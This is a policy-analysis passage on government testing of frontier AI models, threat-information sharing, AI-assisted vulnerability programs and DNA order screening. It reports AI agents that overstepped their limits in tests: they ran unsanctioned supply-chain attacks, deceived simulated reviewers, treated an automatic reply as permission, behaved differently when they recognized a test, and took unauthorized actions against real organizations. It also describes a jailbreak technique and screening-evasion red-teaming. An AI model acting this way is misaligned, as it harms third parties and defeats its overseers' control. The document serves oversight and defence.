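The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Anthropic and the agency then built a safeguard together. It is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads conversations and separates those that look like an attempt to develop a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or history.

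Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could easily have built the classifier alone. Anthropic couldn't lawfully collect the secret facts that make some nuclear questions much more dangerous than others, and the NNSA couldn't look through Anthropic users' private conversations to see what people ask. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic used them to write the classifier's instructions. They tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts.

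Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. It flagged 94.8 per cent of the questions about weapons and none of the harmless ones.

These are strong results for a first version, but a few hundred prompts can't establish how rare false alarms are. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 150 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 20,000 false alarms, and reviewers might overlook a handful of dangerous conversations among them. Real attackers will also disguise their questions more carefully than people writing a first set of test prompts.

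The filter is nevertheless one of the clearest cases of a partnership doing something a company could not have done alone. It probably reduces the risk of nuclear attack only slightly, since a bomb requires fissile material that no chatbot can supply. The same method could matter more for hacking, where an attacker may need little besides a computer and good instructions.

### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

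OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it had significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

UK AISI had tested Astra before the release and published its findings on 28 September. It examined whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The researchers used another AI system to simulate the whole exercise, so Astra couldn't reach any real computer, and switched off the OpenAI filters designed to block such behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the set-up.

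GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of the simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests, never did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra sometimes deceived the simulated people who were reviewing its work. In many runs it also asked permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as a yes.

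Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the testers told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (about 8 per cent). A customer could give clearer instructions immediately, though an 8 per cent chance of attacking a third party would still be alarming in a product.

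OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the company said that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and that Astra never did. Both results may be correct, because OpenAI and UK AISI used different scenarios. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was much better behaved than the old one, which makes this the best recent example of why outside testing is useful.

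OpenAI included the outside findings in its system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model, but not in the launch announcement. Six days after the launch, it added a fuller discussion of the limits of its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI was right to add this, but it would have been more useful at launch.

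It is unclear what else the British test changed. OpenAI strengthened its protections before release, but its own assessment of Astra's hacking ability gave it a reason to do that anyway. UK AISI also pointed out that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore best read as evidence of a tendency, not as the share of real jobs in which customers would see an attack.

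In December, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test of raw ability that used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. Both Astra models, again with their cyber safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

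Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but even that rate would still worry the owner of such a network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on UK AISI's new test networks, told organizations to reassess their resilience. Defenders can act on this warning even if the developer changes nothing. The general public can't get the same warning from the American benchmark because it is classified.

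So far UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, the results can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than their rivals. OpenAI could fairly complain if it got worse publicity merely because its models were tested first.

### When a test causes harm

Government testers have also had an accident. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do.

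*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorized actions, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed. UK AISI accepts that this lack of instruction may have contributed.

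UK AISI disclosed the incident within days. By 1 October it had changed the security of its test systems and acknowledged that work remained. The simulated test of Astra avoided the danger, but a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it would in real life. A test on the open internet is more realistic, but it can hurt people who never agreed to take part. With models this capable, testers should usually accept the less realistic result.

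The incident also suggests that models can be dangerous before release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' systems during the companies' own tests, before any government deadline would have applied. The order's 30-day period comes just before a model goes to trusted partners, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

### Companies choose what to submit, and nothing follows automatically

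Developers choose which models, if any, to offer for testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests are also meant for American models, so attackers could switch to foreign ones.

The order does not require a developer to act if its model scores high on the hacking benchmark or has weak safeguards. Designation as a covered frontier model leads only to an invitation to share the model with the government. The order sets no score at which the developer must delay the release, and it does not provide for a second test to confirm that the developer has fixed a problem.

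Officials can still react in other ways, as Anthropic found in June. This makes the consequences of a test hard to predict, which may discourage cooperation more than a fixed penalty would. If a developer thinks submitting a model adds a 5 per cent chance of an export ban that would cost it $1 billion, taking part has an expected cost of $50 million, excluding the cost of any delay. A rule that specified exactly which results would lead to which restrictions would let developers plan for a bad result and give them less reason to hide one.

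The government could also discourage companies from refusing tests by buying only from those that submit their models, or by giving closer scrutiny to those that refuse. Large developers may already expect this, but a scheme that depends on unspoken threats is hard for outsiders to evaluate.

### Should the NSA mark its own benchmark?

The NSA director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. A threshold set too high would miss dangerous models, and one set too low would overload the reviewers. The public would probably not find out about either error.

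The NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that finds new security flaws is useful to it as well as worrying. That is a good reason for somebody else to check its ratings, though it doesn't mean that its officials would rate models dishonestly.

One argument for NSA testing is that few other organizations could do the work. The NSA knows which attacks succeed against well-defended networks and which flaws foreign governments are exploiting, and it can't publish that knowledge without helping attackers. An academic panel without security clearances would be testing for outdated attacks.

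Liu's proposal partly meets this objection. The Defense Department would appoint research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so Liu thinks the extra time and cost would be manageable.

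The centres depend on the government, though, often on the same department as the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Even so, a second opinion from people with security clearances would be clearly better than none.

### CAISSI's independence

CAISI's more immediate problem is that it has been losing leaders and moving closer to the White House. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

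In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

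There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the worry is plausible because the White House wants American companies to lead in AI and an honest test can embarrass one of them. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. While it published, outsiders could at least have noticed if its reports suddenly became more favorable to companies. The Associated Press contrasts this with US car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results.

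Some people see advantages in the new arrangement, because a testing centre that has the president's attention may get more money and quicker cooperation from other agencies. CAISSI needs both, and its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

However, these benefits don't require secrecy or informal reporting. Congress could give CAISI a larger budget and a director with a fixed term, and let the White House see the results only when everyone else does. Dangerous details could go into a classified annex. UK AISI is also part of a government department, and it still publishes unflattering findings.

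### Commercial secrets and delay

Companies have good reasons to want testers to be discreet. An unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could learn a lot from an early description of its capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers who take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that collecting these details in government systems would create a target for thieves. If testers published everything they learned, developers would probably stop volunteering their best models.

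Most of these secrets lose their value once a model is on sale. Testers could promise to say nothing until release and publish a summary soon afterwards, as UK AISI did 25 days after Astra came out. The summary could state whether the safeguards were on and how many of the serious problems the company had fixed. Publishing on the day of release would be better, because customers decide early whether to trust a new model.

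Delay is a harder problem because the state of the art can change within a month, as it did in 2026. When the White House finished its framework at the start of August, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.6, which could not solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and solved it every time. A developer can lose its lead during a 30-day wait, and hospitals and banks have to wait for a better tool that they could use to find their weaknesses.

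Designing a test that remains difficult takes far longer than running one. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to solve Zero Energy, so testers with enough computers could repeat the test dozens of times in a week. UK AISI built a series of harder networks after Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier one in April, and models had solved the hardest of them by December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

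The NSA will have the same difficulty with its benchmark. If it keeps its August threshold, nearly every new frontier model may soon cross it, and the designation will no longer help officials decide which models need the most attention. More money for designing tests between releases would probably improve security more than a longer wait before each release.

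## Sharing threat information and giving defenders early access

UK AISI's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra could reach network owners because the institute published it, but much of what AI companies learn about misuse never leaves the company. Under voluntary arrangements, companies share some of this information with one another and with governments, along with warnings about dangerous capabilities and software flaws. They also give selected defenders access, before public release, to models that are good at finding such flaws.

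### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers share threat information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry launched in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six had signed a sharing agreement by March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover.

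The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members may share:

- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human direction.

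Suppose a tester at one company discovers that hiding a question about nerve agents inside computer code gets it past the safety filter. An attacker who finds the same trick can try it on every company's model. If the tester's employer sends the wording to the other five members, those companies can check their own filters the same day.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance on biology and hacking questions that could be innocent or dangerous. But the update doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a safeguard that a company fixed because of one. Outsiders know who joined, but not how much each member shares or what changed as a result.

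### What discourages sharing

The Forum has a good reason not to publish jailbreaks, which are information hazards, but it could still publish how many warnings its members sent and how many led to a fix. Members could also publish a hash of each warning, as Anthropic (2026) does for each software flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description of the flaw, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

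Competition law makes rivals wary of exchanging information. If two developers tell each other about a dangerous capability and both then delay their models, regulators might suspect them of agreeing to restrict supply. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep the exchanges within antitrust law. Jailbreaks are fairly safe to share because they don't reveal prices or release dates. Sharing information about a new capability is riskier, since it may reveal what a company is about to sell.

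A written warning can also become evidence against the company that sent it. If a company tells its rivals that its model gives useful advice on nerve agents, and somebody later uses that advice in an attack, the victims' lawyers could use the message to show that the company knew of the danger. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for those who share information responsibly. Such protection could stop courts from treating a warning as an admission of fault, but it shouldn't excuse a company that knew of a danger and did nothing.

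Members may also free ride, receiving warnings while sending few or none. Suppose sending a warning sets a company back 2 units, in staff time and embarrassment, and benefits each of the other five by 1 unit. The group gains 3 overall, but the sender loses 2. If all six send one warning each, every company gains 3. A company that sends none while the other five each send one gains 5. Free riding is easier to notice among six members than in a large trade association, and publishing the number of warnings each member sends would discourage it further.

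A bigger weakness is the group's limited membership. Its six members in June did not include Nvidia or xAI, which both signed the White House accord, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Sharing would help least with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can update the filter on its own servers, but it can't change the copies that people already have.

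### Reports on banned accounts

AI companies share some threat information publicly, in reports that describe users they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's August 2025 account of criminals who used Claude for extortion is one of many. A useful report explains what the users asked the model to do and how the company detected the misuse, so that other developers can search their own logs for the same pattern.

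The number of banned accounts measures a developer's enforcement activity. If 1,000 criminals use a model each year and its developer catches 200 one year and 400 the next, reported bans will double even though the number of people trying to misuse the model hasn't changed. Companies also choose which cases to describe. A banned user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

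More informative measures would be how long each account operated before the company stopped it and how often banned users came back. In the extortion case, the criminals had already stolen people's data, so publishing the case came too late to prevent that attack, though it may have helped prevent later ones.

### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central office for handling software flaws. Companies take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse must coordinate scanning so that they and other organizations don't all search the same code. It must also find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches, the software updates that fix them.

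The administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, on 14 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for receiving reports, and that models including Anthropic's Mythos will help look for flaws.

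The Log4j flaw of 2021 best illustrates the case for a central office. Hackers exploited a small open-source logging tool that many commercial products contained, often without any record of it. Officials and companies needed months to find and fix the affected software. A central office with records of which products contain a component could warn their makers much sooner.

The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize reports of flaws, but gave no figures. How much it adds is also uncertain, because the government already had ways to share cyber threats. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that officials could probably copy some of these methods for AI. If hospitals and banks start installing important patches sooner, that would be much stronger evidence of Gold Eagle's value than the number of reports it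 receives.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A flaw in wolfSSL shows how much work comes after discovery. wolfSSL is an open-source library that billions of devices use for encryption. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, an attacker could have used this to run a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate. For a flaw like this, the usual process is:

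1. The model finds a suspected flaw and, in this case, writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report.
3. The maintainers, who look after the software and are often volunteers, write and test a patch.
4. They release a new version containing the patch.
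5. Device makers and other users install it.

wolfSSL's maintainers had patched the flaw by 22 May 2026. That made a fix available, but a company that sells internet routers would still have to put the new version of wolfSSL into its own software, test it and get it onto its customers' machines. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't guarantee that many people have installed the patches.

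Across all the open-source flaws that Claude models have found, the longest queues are for checking and patching.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

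Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the suspected flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, but many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise.

In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. An average based on finished patches leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, so the typical delay was probably much longer.

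Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The OpenJS Foundation's team for cataloguing security flaws in JavaScript software stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest its volunteers. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the team still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far. No emergency arose during the break, but sending these volunteers more reports would not have helped them work faster.

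Even a finished patch may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the versions people run. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

Patches can also help attackers, who can often find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The convention is to keep details secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy argues this convention now protects users less, because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. If so, publishing a patch quickly is safe only if users also install it quickly.

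### Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

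On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including many in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, which builds on an earlier programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By May, OpenAI had admitted thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, according to Quartz (2026). Members can use models that refuse fewer security requests than the public versions. In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers and reserved a more advanced model for the upper one (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

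| | Glasswing | Daybreak and Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted models | Claude Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, later GPT-6 Cyber |
| Who got in | About 200 organizations invited by June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by May |
| Flaws found | Over 10,000 serious ones by 22 May | No comparable total |
| Flaws fixed | 629 in open-source software by November, plus partners' own fixes | Over 3,000 serious ones by May |
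| Head start over the public | 63 days | None for the underlying models |

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) states that the company's scanning tool, Codex Security, had helped to fix over 500,000 findings by June. OpenAI's systems automatically classified these as fixed, while human reviewers had marked 70,000 as fixed. Neither figure measures how many of the findings an attacker could have used, so the 3,000 serious flaws are a better guide.

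OpenAI has also tried to reduce the burden on maintainers. Its Patch the Planet scheme pays security researchers to check findings and prepare fixes before maintainers see them. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. The bottleneck is checking and fixing bugs, so similar help would probably be more useful to wolfSSL's maintainers than more bug reports.

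Anthropic's numbers have attracted criticism. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings. However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic knows of 629 patches in all. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that others found the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding.

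VulnCheck has better evidence about the quality of the unchecked reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real applies only to those that outside firms reviewed. One project can't establish the error rate for the unreviewed findings, but curl's results show why maintainers want reports checked before they receive them.

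### How long defenders had

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, on 9 June. The first partners therefore had 63 days of early access, less than the 90 days the software industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw. Partners announced on 2 June had at most a week, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

Defenders kept some of their advantage after 9 June. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Defenders' lead then depended on Fable's filters and on how soon another company released an equally capable model.

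Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 with broad blocks on cybersecurity tasks, giving up much of the precision. This was a reasonable way to protect defenders' head start, but it also kept the model's best security skills from small companies that weren't partners. The export controls on Fable that month also covered Mythos 5, so they affected defenders too.

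Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after three months. OpenAI's scheme gives defenders fewer restrictions but not earlier access than the public. OpenAI offered defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Cyber came two months after Astra. A public model's filters therefore have to work from the day it is released.

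### Flaws found and harm prevented

The numbers of flaws found, reports sent and partners admitted measure only activity. A patch is better evidence of improved security because it removes an opportunity for attack on machines where it is installed. The best evidence that early access helped comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148 using an earlier Claude model. It may also have put more staff time into the later search, but the difference is so large that the better model probably accounts for much of it.

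Firefox was still vulnerable to the next model after those fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 serious flaws in the browser, which Mozilla began fixing soon afterwards. Some of these flaws may have been in new code. Defenders will need access to each stronger model as it arrives, so 63 days with one model is not enough.

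Very few figures measure harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let strangers read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws weren't much use to attackers. It could equally mean that defenders fixed them in time. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that other people found and that took longer to fix would help show which explanation is right.

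The clearest example of prevented harm is small. At a bank in the Glasswing programme, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. An ordinary fraud check might also have caught it.

### Choosing trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is a sensible start, but it favours large organizations, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it.

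Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for early access based on what an organization does. For example, a rule might admit any organization that maintains software many hospitals rely on, can keep the model secure and has staff to fix the flaws it finds. Liu argues that without public criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organization is eligible.

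Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. Early access is commercially valuable because a security company with the best model can offer its customers a service that rivals can't. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* invites such companies to apply as partners but warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. A rejected company would have more reason to trust the decision if it could check itself against a public standard.

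The main argument against admitting more partners is that any of them could leak access. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with 50 partners and 18 per cent with 200. But NIST could have clear criteria and still keep the group small, by setting strict security conditions and telling applicants what they are.

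Smaller operators need different help. The order directs officials to make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital rarely writes its own software, so it usually needs someone to install patches more than it needs a model that finds flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, through which the company has promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services, is closer to what such a hospital needs. The $1 billion is a commitment, and its value will depend on how many operators get practical help.

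Foreign defenders depend on American companies for early access to these models. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the European Union access to GPT-5.5-Cyber before Anthropic made a comparable offer. By late June OpenAI also had access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If the US government helps to select partners, it may be tempted to put American organizations first. That could also hurt American hospitals and banks, because they run some software that people in other countries maintain.

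## Voluntary screening of DNA orders

A criminal can use a working hacking program from an AI model the same day they get it, but someone who gets the design of a virus or toxin still has to make it, which often means buying DNA. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a supplier online, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step "a key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical.

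Unlike safeguards inside an AI model, DNA order screening still applies when an attacker switches models, because the supplier can examine the order whichever model helped to write it. The Biden administration wrote its 2024 screening rules under the president's executive order on AI, and the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), presents them as a way to manage AI's risks.

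Screening is one of several obstacles. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that some biosecurity specialists see ordering DNA as just the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to get a pathogen.

### What a supplier checks

Under the industry's main protocol, a company that receives an order does roughly the following:

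1. Software compares the sequence with databases that include DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins.
2. The company asks for the customer's name, institution and address, and checks the name against government lists.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, looks further into the customer or refuses to sell.
4. The company keeps its records for eight years and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

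Screening software now costs much less than experts' time, and Epstein and colleagues list two free systems, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism. False alarms waste a lot of the experts' time. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the leading program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin.

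DNA prices have fallen steeply, putting careful suppliers under growing pressure from rivals that don't screen, because reviewing flagged orders takes a larger share of revenue as prices fall. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and reviewing each flagged order costs $120 in expert time. Review costs $120,000 a year, or 1.2 per cent of revenue. If competition cuts the price to $25 and nothing else changes, the share rises to 4.8 per cent.

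### An industry writes its own rules

A few companies were screening DNA orders by the early 2000s, before any government asked them to. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company, ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. The story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices, partly to have a say in any regulation that followed. They agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

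Companies then disagreed about how much checking was enough. In 2009 a group of German suppliers was finishing a code of conduct that required an expert to review the results. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly. Pressure from within the industry led the two to withdraw the proposal by September, which kept companies from competing by lowering their standards. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires expert review.

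The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance in October 2010, asking suppliers to check customers and to use software that could find a dangerous stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, inside a longer order. The guidance was voluntary even for scientists who received federal money, and some in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than they already met.

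In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with screening was widespread. It also suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. Federal grantees and contractors made up such a large share of customers that few suppliers could do without their business.

### The 1918 influenza test

A test in October 2023 gave reason to doubt the value of this compliance. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told a US Senate committee that 36 of them shipped the fragments. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that the 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members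 tested.

By those numbers, 24 of the 25 suppliers outside the consortium (96 per cent) also shipped, compared with 92 per cent of members, a difference of one company at most. Members had promised to screen orders and have experts review doubtful ones, but in this test they did hardly any better than companies that had made no such promise. The result resembles the findings on pollution under Responsible Care.

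The suppliers have a partial defence, because a shipment alone doesn't show whether a company missed the fragment or recognized it and judged the buyer to be genuine, and the consortium's protocol allows sales to legitimate laboratories. A single fragment also can't infect anyone. But the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports the researchers' conclusion that nearly all the screening practices of the time "failed to reject lightly disguised orders", and that the team received all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus. Judging buyers to be genuine is therefore unlikely to explain nearly all of the 36 shipments.

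The figures are three years old, and suppliers may have improved since. Still, the test let outsiders check both members and non-members directly, without relying on the companies' own claims. Outsiders can rarely do this in AI security.

### AI-designed proteins

The industry did better in the second test. Microsoft researchers and partners from DNA suppliers and screening organizations examined whether screening software could recognize hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Four commercial DNA synthesis companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's website.

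The team used AI to generate genetic codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The software missed thousands of them, according to Microsoft's page on the study. After the partners wrote and installed an update, the software flagged 97 per cent of the AI-designed variants.

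These figures measure how well the software works, not how many weapons it stopped. A designed protein may fold badly or do nothing. The researchers tested designs on computers and didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

A follow-up by the Microsoft team, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the updated programs on much shorter pieces of DNA. Two reliably detected dangerous pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. The researchers still want new methods, because current programs look for similarity to known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly said that the harder task ahead is to predict which newly created proteins would be dangerous. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an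 inflection point*, are more hopeful. They report that NIST is developing ways to test what screening programs can detect, and argue that standards based on what a sequence does would be harder to evade than fixed lists.

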